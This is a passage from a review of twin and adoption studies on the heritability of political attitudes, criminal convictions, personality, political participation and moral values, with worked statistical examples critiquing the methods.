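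The age pattern is relevant to the dispute about equal environments. If parents made identical twins politically alike by treating them alike, the effect should be strongest while the twins live at home. Hatemi and colleagues argue that critics would have to suppose a special environment that takes effect only after adolescence. This rules out most explanations based on childhood treatment, but not adult contact, because identical twins may stay close after leaving home while fraternal twins drift apart. The evidence against adult contact as an explanation is still the weak correlation between contact and political similarity.

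German data support the age pattern only in part. Hufer and colleagues, as summarised by Kandler and colleagues, compared the left–right orientation of adolescents and young adults. They found a larger genetic share and a smaller passive gene–environment correlation in the young adults, as expected if the home that parents provide gradually loses influence. Kandler and colleagues preregistered the same prediction for authoritarianism and dominance, but found no significant change in the genetic share or the passive correlation among twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. The influence of the environment shared only by twins did grow with age. It had no detectable effect on authoritarianism at 15 but a significant one in adulthood. Adult twins may keep influencing each other's views. If identical twins do so more than fraternal twins, part of the apparent genetic influence on authoritarianism in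 adults is due to this mutual influence.

### Temperament or chosen surroundings

Nuclear power and school busing became political issues only a generation or two before the Virginia survey, too recently for evolution to have produced genes for opinions on them. One explanation for the genetic influence on such opinions is that genes affect temperament, which makes some policies more attractive than others. Schwabe and colleagues cite research in which conservatives tended to react with more disgust than liberals, and a person who is easily disgusted or alarmed may prefer strict rules. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) also state in their twin study, *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, that political personality shares genetic influences with trust and altruism.

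The other explanation gives surroundings a larger role. A young woman with mildly liberal leanings may choose a liberal university, make liberal friends there and become much more liberal as a result. Her identical twin, with the same leanings, is likely to choose similar company. Twin studies count this process as genetic (A), even though it works through the influence of friends and the university. The two explanations overlap, since temperament influences which company people like.

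The teenagers' results are evidence against temperament acting alone. Identical twins of 15 already share a temperament, yet their politics were no more alike than those of fraternal twins. Either the family's influence overrides temperament until the children leave home, or many teenagers do not yet have opinions firm enough for temperament to affect. If the genetic share grew mainly because people choose their own surroundings, it should keep growing as their choices accumulate, but in the 2009 study it stayed level after the early twenties. For authoritarianism, Kandler and colleagues did not detect any growth even between 15 and 27, though with three age groups of modest size they could easily have missed a gradual rise.

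Results for single items gave little support to Alford and colleagues' prediction that attitudes close to personality would be the most heritable. School prayer was at the top of the list, as predicted, but property tax tied with it, and abortion and gay rights were in the lower half.

A Danish study allows a more direct test because it followed the same adults for a decade. According to PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, 2,471 pairs of twins answered questions about their ideology in 2009, 2012 and 2019. Genes and environment both contributed to the stability of their views, while changes came from the environment. If adults kept moving into surroundings that suited their genes, and those surroundings kept changing their views, genes should have contributed to the changes too. Any such process therefore seems to be largely over by the time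 people are settled adults. To observe it, researchers would have to record twins' friends, studies and news sources before they leave home and again a few years later.

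## Adoption studies, from court records to political attitudes, 1981 to 2021

Adoption studies independently check the twin results, because they do not depend on comparing identical with fraternal twins. If they show as much genetic influence as twin studies do, special treatment of identical twins cannot explain the twin results. Adoptive families also show directly whether parents pass on attitudes other than through genes, which researchers in the Virginia and German studies had to infer from a model.

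### Authoritarian attitudes in Minnesota

Psychologists had long traced authoritarian attitudes to upbringing. McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues point out in *Authoritarianism revisited* that these psychologists wrongly took the likeness between parents and children as proof that parents had taught the attitudes. Sandra Scarr and Richard Weinberg tested the role of upbringing in a study of Minnesota families published in 1981. Parents and their children, who were in their late teens or early twenties, filled in the F scale, a questionnaire about obedience, convention and punishment. Children raised by their biological parents resembled them in authoritarianism, but adopted children hardly resembled their adoptive parents, even though they had lived with them since infancy.

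Scores on the F scale also fell as verbal ability rose, and Scarr and Weinberg suspected that children were inheriting the ability more than the attitude. This is plausible because agreement with any statement on the scale counts as authoritarian, so a person who tends to agree with vague, solemn sentences scores high whatever they think about obedience. But ability is also linked to politics on measures other than the F scale. In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) found that IQ predicted political beliefs in more than 300 adoptive and biological families, also in Minnesota.

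The lack of resemblance in adoptive families is harder to reconcile with the twin studies of teenagers, in which the home seemed to matter a good deal and genes seemed to have no effect until about age 20. Teenage twins may get their shared views from friends and school, which would make them more like each other without making them more like their parents.

### Danish court records

Questionnaires depend on what people will admit. For crime, Scandinavian registers offer a record that neither the adoptee nor the parents wrote. An early Danish analysis followed 1,145 men adopted in and around Copenhagen, according to the National Academies' *Danish Adoption Studies*. Sarnoff Mednick and his colleagues then extended the work to the whole country and published the main results in 1984. Mednick, Gabrielli and Hutchings (1996), in *Genetic Factors in the Etiology of Criminal Behavior*, describe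 the sample as all 14,427 adoptions by non-relatives in Denmark between 1924 and 1947. They counted court convictions among the adoptees and both sets of parents. For the sons with complete records, the results were:

| Birth parents | Adoptive parents | Sons | Sons with a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conviction | No conviction | 2,492 | 13.5% |
| No conviction | Conviction | 204 | 14.7% |
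| Conviction | No conviction | 1,226 | 20.0% |
| Conviction | Conviction | 143 | 24.5% |

Among adopted sons whose adoptive parents had no convictions, the conviction rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for those with a convicted birth parent, a difference about five times the standard error. Of the sons in this group with a convicted birth parent, four in five still had no conviction themselves. The association held for property crime but not for violent crime.

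The adoptive parents' record seems to matter much less, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Few convicted people became adoptive parents, so only 347 of the men had a convicted adoptive parent. Having one was associated with a conviction rate 1.2 points higher among sons of unconvicted birth parents and 4.5 points higher among sons with a convicted birth parent. The precision-weighted average of these differences is about 2 points, with a standard error of about 2, which is compatible with no effect and with one nearly as large as that of the birth parents.

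Adoptive parents' convictions are also a narrow measure of the home environment, because a couple with no convictions can still raise a boy on a street where other boys steal. Baker, Mack and colleagues (1989), in *Sex Differences in Property Crime in a Danish Adoption Cohort*, reanalysed the property crimes of 6,129 male and 7,065 female adoptees. They found that genes mattered to a similar degree in both sexes and that the family environment also mattered.

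Register studies produced conflicting results. In Sweden, Michael Bohman traced 2,324 adoptees born in Stockholm between 1930 and 1949, a sample described in the National Research Council's *Swedish Adoption Study* (1994). His first analysis linked alcohol abuse in sons to alcohol abuse in their birth parents but found no such link for crime.

Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour in a 2002 meta-analysis. In their best model, additive genetic effects accounted for 32% of the variance, non-additive genetic effects for 9%, the shared environment for 16% and the non-shared environment for 43%. These estimates predict a correlation of 0.57 for identical twins and about 0.34 for fraternal twins, if the non-additive effects consist of dominance. Under the same assumption, they predict a correlation of 0.16 both for unrelated siblings in one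 adoptive home and for an adopted child and a birth parent.

Adoption studies that compared siblings found family influences about as strong as twin studies did. Those that compared parents with children found weaker effects of both genes and the shared environment. The agreement between the sibling and twin studies supports the twin method. The parent-child estimates may be lower because siblings usually answer the same questions at about the same age, while a study of parents and children can compare a man's court record from 1950 with his daughter's behaviour at school.

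All of these findings concern harmful behaviour. In the Minnesota twin study of 2001, altruism and antisocial behaviour were uncorrelated and seemed to have different causes, so the Danish findings on adopted sons are weak evidence about why some people are kinder than others.

### The Colorado result

Personality questionnaires come closer to measuring kindness, but twin and adoption studies that used them gave conflicting results. In the mid-1970s Robert Plomin and John DeFries started the Colorado Adoption Project, which followed children from birth. In 1998 Plomin and four colleagues compared the personalities of 240 adopted 16-year-olds with those of their birth and adoptive parents. *The Lost Study* (Joseph, 2013) gives a detailed and hostile account of how they handled the result.

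The sample included 238 birth mothers, 49 birth fathers and 469 adoptive parents, and a control group of 245 children growing up with their biological parents. The adoptees joined their adoptive families at an average age of 29 days. Around the time of the birth, the birth and adoptive parents described their own emotionality, activity, sociability and impulsivity. The children described themselves every year from age 9 to 16, and at 16 they answered the same questionnaire as the parents.

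If the heritability of 40% that twin studies usually reported for such traits were all additive, birth parents and their children should correlate at 0.20. The table sets this beside what Plomin's team found, and beside the prediction if nearly all the genetic influence came from dominance:

| Pairs | Observed | If A = 0.40 | If A = 0.02 and dominance = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth parent and adopted child | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
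| Adoptive parent and adopted child | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent and child in ordinary families | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

With 240 children, the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.065, so chance probably doesn't explain a gap of 0.19. Selective placement doesn't explain it either, because it would have raised the correlation.

Plomin's team concluded that non-additive genetic effects were the likely explanation. A parent passes on only one of her two copies of each gene, so dominance, one such effect, doesn't make parent and child more alike, while identical twins share its full effect. A trait could therefore be 40% heritable in the broad sense even if birth parents and their children were no more alike on it than strangers.

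Joseph, a clinical psychologist and long-standing critic of twin research, reads the same number as evidence that genes have little or no influence on personality. In 1985 Plomin and DeFries had themselves written that researchers generally considered adoption the most powerful method in the field. Joseph argues that when its result contradicted the twin studies, they should have doubted the twin studies. Instead, he says, they added an explanation after the fact that would have let them conclude in favour of genes whether the correlation was 0.01 or 0.50. He also objects that they used a model to derive a heritability of 14% from the near-zero correlation, and that they left the correlation out of their abstract.

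The complaint about the abstract is fair, but the 14% is easier to explain than Joseph suggests. The model used all three kinds of parents, and doubling the 0.07 from the ordinary families gives 0.14. The figure is not independent evidence, however, because those parents provided both genes and home.

Neither reading fits the rest of the evidence well. If dominance explained nearly everything, fraternal twins would correlate at only about 0.11 when identical twins correlate at 0.40. In the meta-analysis of all twin studies, the average correlations for temperament and personality were 0.23 for fraternal twins and 0.47 for identical twins. Dominance could still be the answer if the shared environment made up the difference by accounting for about 14% of the variance, but then twin studies would be wrong about the home's influence. Joseph's preferred explanation, special treatment of identical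 twins, doesn't account for the fraternal correlation of 0.23, which is several times the correlation between parents and the children they raised.

Even ordinary families showed little of the expected resemblance (0.07), which suggests a different cause. Twins describe themselves at the same age, but the Colorado parents answered as adults and the children answered 16 years later as teenagers. If partly different genes affect sociability at 16 and at 30, all parent-child correlations will be low, whether or not the child was adopted.

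The Texas Adoption Project gives this a little support. In *Personality Resemblance in Adoptive Families*, Loehlin, Horn and Willerman (1981) tested 300 adoptive families and found median correlations under 0.10 for biological and adoptive relatives alike. According to Joseph, the project was reporting correlations of 0.07 to 0.17 between birth parents and the children they had given up by 2010. Doubling these correlations implies an additive heritability of 14% to 34%, which is higher than the Colorado estimate but still mostly below the twin estimates.

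### Callousness, warmth and the missing studies of kindness

The Colorado questionnaire had no questions about sympathy or helping. The closest adoption evidence comes from the Early Growth and Development Study, an American project that follows adoptees and their birth and adoptive parents. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied callous-unemotional behaviour, meaning a lack of guilt, affection and concern for others, in 27-month-olds from 561 of its families. Toddlers whose birth mothers had a history of serious antisocial behaviour were more callous-unemotional, despite having little or no contact with those mothers. Toddlers were less so if observers had seen their adoptive mothers praise and encourage them more at 18 months. When the adoptive mother was especially encouraging, the birth mother's history no longer predicted callousness.

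This is stronger evidence for an effect of warmth than the British twin study of parental affection, because the warm parents and considerate children were not genetically related and the observers had no stake in the answer. An affectionate baby may still draw more praise from its mother. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* summarises another study from the same project, which found a process of this kind in 316 families. Birth mothers who scored one standard deviation lower on behavioural motivation, roughly the drive to seek out rewards, had toddlers who scored 0.17 of a standard deviation lower on social motivation. These less sociable toddlers received more hostility from their adoptive parents, and that hostility predicted disruptive behaviour with other children, a sequence that a twin study would count as entirely genetic.

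A child can feel guilt and affection and still seldom share a toy, so callousness is not the reverse of kindness. Adoption researchers have produced almost nothing on ordinary helping, sharing and comforting, and the heritability estimates for these behaviors rest almost entirely on twins. This gap matters because adoption studies could settle whether the genetic effects are mainly additive, which the London questionnaires left open. If altruism has a heritability of 51% and the effects are purely additive, adults who were adopted as infants should correlate with their birth parents at about 0.26. The nurturance scores pointed to 7% additive and 42% non-additive effects. If the non-additive effects were mostly dominance, the correlation should be about 0.04. A study as large as Colorado's could distinguish between these two patterns.

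### Political attitudes after thirty

The evidence on political attitudes is much better. In *Parent contributions to the development of political attitudes*, Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered analysis of adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. The families had joined the research between 1998 and 2004, when the children were teenagers. Most of the adoptees had come from abroad, at an average age of under five months.

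The design compares parent–child correlations in households with biological children and households with adopted children, without data on the adoptees' birth parents. Only the biological children share genes with the parents who raise them, so the difference between the two correlations estimates half of A. In a hypothetical example, if a parent's attitude correlated at 0.40 with a biological child's and at 0.15 with an adopted child's, A would be about 0.50. This assumes that adoptive parents influence their children as much as other parents do. If adoptees identify less with the people who raised them, the method counts some of the home's influence as genetic.

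*Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* covers seven attitudes in 394 families. It reports significant genetic and non-genetic transmission from both mothers and fathers for most of the attitudes. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism. The parental environment had its largest influence on political orientation and on egalitarianism, the belief that groups should be equal.

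The division is consistent with the twin results. Where people place themselves politically is a label, much like party affiliation, which twins also seemed to get largely from their families. A scale of religiousness measures how devout a person is rather than their denomination, and twin studies had linked devoutness to genes. Egalitarianism is roughly the opposite of social dominance orientation, which the first German study also traced mostly to shared environments. The later and larger survey, however, found no significant influence of parents on social dominance orientation.

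Children in their thirties have usually lived away from home for a decade or more, so the result counts against the idea that parents' influence ends when children leave. But the influence may still be small. Suppose a parent's attitude correlates at 0.20 with an adopted child's, and the two parents' attitudes correlate at 0.65. Each parent then has a direct effect of 0.20/1.65, or 0.12, and together they account for 2 × 0.12² × 1.65, or about 5%, of the variance in the children's attitudes. A twin study could easily miss an effect that small. The difference from the Virginia families, where parents' direct effect never exceeded 0.11, is therefore smaller than the two conclusions suggest.

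### Voting and running for office

Swedish registers let researchers study political behaviour as well as attitudes. Voting and serving on a local council take time and mostly benefit other people, so they are closer to prosocial behaviour than an opinion on property tax is. In *Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting*, Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014) used official voting records. Birth parents' and adoptive parents' turnout both predicted whether adoptees voted at around age 40, and the two contributed about equally. A 2022 follow-up covered three elections and found that adoptive parents' influence was about twice as large as birth parents' overall. Adoptive parents' influence was strongest at 18 and birth parents' at 50, which resembles the change with age in twins' attitudes.

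Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, turned to a much rarer act. They matched 10,141 adoptees born between 1960 and 1980, and nearly two million other Swedes of the same age, to the lists of candidates in ten elections. More than 80% of the candidacies were for municipal councils. Among people who had grown up with their biological parents, 2.3% had run at least once. The table shows how many percentage points a parent's candidacy added to the child's chance of running, with standard errors in brackets for the adoptees:

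| Who ran | Own parents | Adoptee's birth parents | Adoptee's adoptive parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either parent | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.3) | 3.4 (0.9) |
| Father | 5.3 | 5.7 (2.3) | 3.0 (1.3) |
| Mother | 6.3 | 1.4 (1.5) | 5.9 (1.7) |

The effects of birth and adoptive parents add up to 6.9 points, which is not significantly different from the 5.4 in ordinary families. This is what one would expect if adoptive families work much like others.

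Oskarsson and his colleagues tested several explanations for the birth parents' effect. Men's conscription test scores for cognitive ability and military aptitude did not account for it. The results also held when birth and adoptive parents lived in different counties, and when the parents had stood for office but never won a seat, so a well-known family name is an unlikely cause.

They also found a strong link between adoptive mothers and daughters, and suggested that daughters take their mothers as role models. The evidence for differences between mothers and fathers is weak, though. The gap between the effects of birth fathers and birth mothers is only about one and a half standard errors, and no obvious genetic mechanism would produce it. Political people also tend to marry each other, and when the model included all four parents at once, the adoptive mother's effect shrank to 3.4 points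 and was no longer statistically significant.

Other researchers have not found the same balance. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation*, a twin-family study of adolescents and young adults, found virtually no effect of the parental environment. The scale used to express the effects may explain part of the conflict. Because few people ever run for office, an effect of 3.4 points is large relative to the base rate but corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05. *The Role of Pre-and Post-Birth Factors in the Transmission of Political Engagement* (2025) surveyed parents and grown children in Minnesota about voting, contacting politicians, attending public meetings and the duty to stay informed. Genes appeared to matter more than the home for three of the four, but only the genetic effect on the sense of duty was significant at the 5% level.

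Even where birth parents have a clear effect, it may vary from place to place. Oskarsson told PsyPost that a predisposition towards politics may matter only in the right circumstances (Dolan, 2018, *New study finds evidence that political ambition can be genetically inherited*).

### Placement, early contact and the range of homes

The Texas researchers wrote that selective placement, the matching of children to adopters, seemed to be part of every agency's procedures, and Oskarsson and his colleagues think that some persisted in Sweden despite changes in the guidelines. The resulting bias is often small. If birth and adoptive parents correlate at 0.20 on a trait, and the adoptive parents' effect is 0.15, matching adds 0.20 × 0.15, or 0.03, to the child's correlation with the birth parents. Researchers can correct for this if they have data on both sets of parents. The Minnesota researchers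 lack such data, but agencies placing children from abroad usually knew too little about the birth parents to match them.

The effects of contact before adoption are harder to rule out. Most of the Swedish adoptees moved to their new homes between 3 and 12 months of age, compared with about one month in Colorado. In the Swedish candidacy data, the birth father's effect was larger than the birth mother's. This doesn't support an effect of pregnancy or early care, but the estimates are too imprecise to exclude one. Adoptees' knowledge of their birth parents could also inflate the parents' apparent influence, though only a small fraction of Swedish adoptees asked for the records.

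Screening creates the opposite problem for the home. By turning away applicants who are poor, ill or violent, agencies narrow the range of homes and so lower C. Suppose that in the whole population A is 0.40, C is 0.20 and E is 0.40, and that adoptive homes keep only part of the variance due to shared environment. The total shrinks too, so the other shares rise:

| Shared-environment variance that remains | A | C | E |
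|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| A quarter | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

If half of the variance due to the home were removed, unrelated siblings would correlate at 0.11 instead of 0.20, and a small study would probably report no effect of the home.

Real adoptive homes vary more than this in some respects. In the Swedish sample, adoptive fathers' years of schooling had a standard deviation of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for fathers raising their own children. In 2007, Matt McGue and colleagues found that the Minnesota adoptive families varied 18% less than non-adoptive families in social and economic status and 41% less in parents' antisocial behaviour and drug problems. Correcting for this did not change how alike adoptive siblings were in delinquency, drug use or IQ. The study did not test kindness, and an effect of cruelty or neglect on kindness would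 be hard to find in homes that an agency had approved.

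## Moral foundations, personal values and moral dilemmas, 2008 to 2025

Questions about parties and policies go out of date and mean different things in different countries. Some psychologists therefore try to measure the general principles behind people's opinions, and twin researchers have used their methods. If these principles are more basic than opinions about busing or property tax, they might also be more heritable.

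The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as abstract goals that people everywhere recognise but rank differently. In his system, self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others) is the opposite of self-enhancement (the pursuit of status and success), and openness to change is the opposite of conservation (tradition, conformity and security). In one questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as a woman who thinks it very important to help those around her, and rate how much each person is like them.

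Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, holds that evolution has prepared people to develop at least five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Cultures then build different moralities on these foundations. Care and fairness are "individualising" because they protect individuals, and the other three are "binding" because they hold groups together. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has items in two formats. In the relevance format, people rate how much a consideration, such as whether someone was harmed, matters when they decide what is right or wrong. In the judgement format, they rate their agreement with statements, such as that all children need to learn respect for authority.

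Sacrificial dilemmas come from philosophy. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Killing one person to save five is consistent with utilitarianism, the view that actions should be judged by their consequences for everyone's welfare. People who refuse to push him may believe, as Kant did, that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, or may just find the idea horrible.

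### A wide range for personal values

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of human values and sorted the results into Schwartz's four groups of values. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The shared environment (C) generally had weaker effects, and the non-shared environment (E) contributed to every value.

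Chance alone could produce much of this range. Suppose a value has a true heritability (A) of 0.45 and no C. In a study of 100 identical and 100 fraternal pairs, the twin formulas estimate A with a standard error of about 0.25, so estimates anywhere from zero to 0.9 are unsurprising. The range includes only significant estimates, which in a study of this size must exceed about 0.49. A correct estimate of 0.45 would be left out, while a chance overestimate of 0.80 would be included. With 1,000 pairs of each type, the threshold falls to about 0.15. A range of significant results thus tends to exaggerate heritability, especially when it includes small studies.

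Random measurement error lowers A, which makes the top of the range, 0.857, suspicious. Genes cannot explain more of the variance in a score than the error-free part, so an A that high would need a reliability of at least 0.857, which short questionnaires rarely have. The estimate may come from a model that removes error first, or from a small study in which fraternal twins happened to be very unlike each other.

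Some of the differences come from how researchers choose a model. If identical twins correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins at 0.30, the formulas give an A of 0.30 and a C of 0.15. A small study cannot distinguish that C from zero, so researchers often drop C from the model. Both correlations are then attributed to genes, and A rises to about 0.48.

The rest of the range may be real, since heritability can differ between values, age groups and countries. But the low C is harder to reconcile with Polderman and colleagues' meta-analysis of all twin studies, in which the average correlations for social values implied a C of 0.33 and an A of only 0.16. Those averages included non-significant results, and the category may have covered attitudes as well as abstract goals.

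### Moral foundations in an Australian twin panel

*Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (Smith, Alford and colleagues, 2017) reported the first twin test of moral foundations theory. The team, led by Kevin Smith, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, derived three predictions from the theory: moral foundations should be stable, changes in them should lead to changes in political attitudes, and differences between people should be partly heritable. Australian twins answered questions about the foundations in about 2008 and again about two years later. Their scores changed substantially, but these changes explained little of the change in their political attitudes, and the team found little evidence of heritability.

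In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology* (2016), Smith says the results suggest that moral intuitions come from people's social environment and unique experiences, "not evolution". But a twin study can't rule out an evolutionary origin, since foundations that everyone inherited alike would have no heritability.

Haidt accepted the logic of the study but rejected the measurements. In *Are moral foundations heritable?* (2016) he published a review that he had written two years earlier, when another journal was considering the paper. The first wave had only two items for each foundation, all in the relevance format, whereas Haidt and his colleagues recommended six and accepted no fewer than four. Three of the ten items were ones they had dropped from their own questionnaire because they worked badly. Haidt checked the effect in data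 from 28,596 people who had answered every item. The last column of the table shows what a true heritability of 0.40 would look like at each level of reliability:

| Items per foundation | Average reliability | Average correlation with ideology, ignoring sign | Observed A if true A = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 2 (first wave) | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

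Smith and colleagues had defended the short scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with the four-item versions. Haidt replied that the short scales were part of the longer ones, so the two had to correlate. When he replaced the answers with random digits, the average of two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four.

This criticism largely invalidates the finding on stability. With reliabilities of 0.53 in the first wave and 0.71 in the second, even a perfectly stable foundation would correlate across waves at only √(0.53 × 0.71), or about 0.61. The study measured ideology with 23 items, so ideology was bound to look more stable. Haidt also disputed the second prediction, arguing that people hold on to a political identity for social reasons and may keep it even if they become somewhat more compassionate or more respectful of authority.

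The criticism is weaker against the finding on heritability. The second wave used a 20-item questionnaire that Haidt and his colleagues accept, though they prefer the 30-item one, and its imperfect reliability would reduce a true heritability of 0.40 only to 0.28. In a supplement to their next paper, *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020), Smith and Hatemi reanalysed both waves and deliberately tried to inflate the estimates. They ignored sex differences and the division into five foundations, and removed every item on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. Heritability still reached only 12% to 14% with the 10 items and 23% to 24% with the 20, and models without any genetic influence fitted just as well.

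That last result does not rule out a genetic effect. By the twin formulas, a study needs about 500 pairs of each type to have an even chance of distinguishing a heritability of 0.24 from zero, and about 1,800 for a heritability of 0.13. The panel is stronger evidence against a high heritability of the questionnaire scores than against a modest one.

### How a common factor can raise heritability

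Zakharin and Bates (2022) reached a very different conclusion from two twin studies with 2,020 people in all. They estimated heritability at 49% for the individualising domain, 66% for the binding domain and 40% for a general factor across all five foundations. These estimates come from a common pathway model, so they apply to unobserved factors that each raise or lower several questionnaire scores together, not to the scores themselves.

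For the binding domain, the model treats a person's scores for loyalty, authority and purity as three imperfect signs of one factor. Each score is the factor multiplied by a loading, plus a remainder that belongs to that score alone. On a standard scale, the loading is the correlation between the score and the factor. If loyalty and authority both have loadings of 0.7, they correlate within one person at

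0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

The next step compares one twin's loyalty with the other twin's authority. The only connection between these two scores runs through the factor, so their correlation is

0.7 × 0.7 × (the twins' correlation on the factor)

Suppose this correlation is 0.323 for identical twins and 0.162 for fraternal twins. Dividing both by 0.49 gives correlations of 0.66 and 0.33 on the factor itself, and the usual formulas give an A of 0.66, a C of zero and an E of 0.34. Random error in the loyalty answers does not affect this result, because it is unrelated to random error in the authority answers. The model does the same for all pairs of scores at once, then divides each remainder into its own genetic and environmental shares.

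The heritability of the factor can be several times that of the scores it comes from. The table assumes that the factor has an A of 0.66 and that the remainders are pure error:

| What the researcher analyses | A if loadings are 0.7 | A if loadings are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One foundation score | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Sum of the three scores | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| The common factor | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In *Problems with Using Sum Scores for Estimating Variance Components*, Neale, Lubke and colleagues (2005) derive this effect for questionnaires in general. If the variation specific to each item is random, summing the items understates both the genetic and the shared environmental influence on the underlying trait. If that variation runs in families, the summed score can overstate or understate these influences.

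A factor model, however, assumes that the items measure the factor equally well in both types of twins. Neale and colleagues warn that this may fail for traits that people observe more easily in others than in themselves, because twins may judge themselves by each other, and identical twins may do so more. If the items measure identical twins more accurately, analyses of summed scores overestimate heritability. For example, if the factor has an A of 0.50 and three scores have loadings of 0.7 in identical twins but 0.6 in fraternal twins, the summed score has an apparent A of about 0.43, compared with 0.37 if the loadings were 0.7 in both. Researchers can detect the problem only by analysing the separate items in both groups together.

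A common pathway model also requires genes and environment to act on the scores through the same factor. If genes made loyalty and authority scores vary together, while churches made authority and purity scores vary together, a single factor would misdescribe both influences. The factor also includes anything else that affects several answers at once, even if it is unrelated to morality, such as a habit of giving high ratings.

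### How far the model answers Smith

Smith and colleagues could have found little heritability in separate foundations even if the broad domains were strongly heritable. If short scales have loadings of about 0.5, a binding factor with a heritability of 66% would produce a heritability of only about 17% in a single foundation score, which most twin samples are too small to detect.

But random measurement error does not so easily explain the reanalysis, in which Smith and Hatemi set aside the five foundations. In a representative American sample, Haidt found a reliability of 0.89 for the 10 relevance items in the 20-item questionnaire when they were pooled into one scale. If the 10 items from the first wave formed an equally reliable scale, and what they had in common was at least 40% heritable, the scale's heritability should have been at least about 0.36. Smith and Hatemi found no heritability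 above 0.14. With 300 twin pairs of each type, the standard error of the heritability estimate would be about 0.15, so chance could account for the gap, but the result casts some doubt on the higher estimates.

The model also provides little support for the theory's central claim that there are five separate foundations. The abstract of the 2022 paper lists genetic effects specific to care, fairness and purity, but the discussion states that three of the five specific effects were not significant, which leaves two. Zakharin and Bates acknowledge that people may learn some distinctions, such as the one between loyalty and authority, entirely from experience. They consider it equally plausible that their samples were too small and their questionnaires too short to detect the missing effects.

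The twin model kept the original five foundations, although earlier research without twins had questioned that structure. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the existing models of the questionnaire and found that none fitted adequately. After five studies with 11,496 people, they settled on seven foundations, dividing loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and separating purity from sanctity.

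The 2022 paper also does not address Smith's finding on stability. To do that, researchers would have to measure the same twins repeatedly. Zakharin and Bates recommend larger, longitudinal studies with fuller questionnaires.

### Dilemmas and utilitarian principles

In the main part of their 2020 paper, Smith and Hatemi gave twins moral dilemmas, the usual method in research on dual process theory. According to this theory, people reject harmful acts because of a quick emotional reaction and accept them after slower reasoning about the consequences. Smith and Hatemi found consistent and significant heritability in the answers. They had cast doubt on the heritability of moral foundations, but this finding shows that their methods do not always give a null result. They concluded that some measures pick up genetic influences on moral decisions and others do not.

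It is less clear what a heritable answer to a dilemma means. A person might push the man off the footbridge out of concern for the five people on the track, or because hurting someone does not trouble him much. Smith and Hatemi note research by Guy Kahane and colleagues which found that willingness to sacrifice someone in a dilemma had little to do with other utilitarian beliefs. Kahane's team later developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures instrumental harm and impartial beneficence separately. Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence distinctively frame cognitive representations*, define instrumental harm as a permissive attitude towards harming others for the greater good, and impartial beneficence as impartial concern for other people's welfare. Typical statements are that harming an innocent person is right if it is necessary to help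 several others (instrumental harm), and that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do a great deal of good elsewhere (impartial beneficence).

Timothy Bates gave this scale to 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins from the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study. According to Kara-Yakoubian's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (2025), heritability was 58% for impartial beneficence, 42% for instrumental harm and 52% for utilitarian leanings overall. Shared environment had minimal influence. Impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were associated with mostly different genes, so people genetically inclined to care about strangers are not much more likely than others to accept harm for the greater good.

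This separation is the most informative result. If both halves of the scale measured one utilitarian outlook, they should share most of their genetic influences, but they don't. The total score's heritability of 52% adds little, because the heritability of a total made up of two unrelated halves is roughly the average of theirs, here 50%. The separation is also consistent with Kahane's doubts about dilemmas, since a heritable willingness to sacrifice one person for five is poor evidence of a heritable concern for humanity.

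The individual estimates are imprecise. If these figures count individual twins, at most about 220 identical and 310 fraternal pairs took part. The twin formulas would then give standard errors for A of about 0.14 for impartial beneficence and 0.16 for instrumental harm, so the difference between 58% and 42% could easily be due to chance. The standard error of C would be about 0.12, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a true C of 0.20.

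Philosophers also disagree about what the scale measures. Mihailov (2021), in *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, argues that the items on impartial beneficence do not distinguish utilitarian from Kantian moral philosophy, the contrast in Bates's title. Kant also thought that people have a duty to help others, so a committed Kantian could agree with many of the items. The 58% may therefore apply to how demanding people think morality is, whichever theory they hold.

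### Values, temperament or a way of answering

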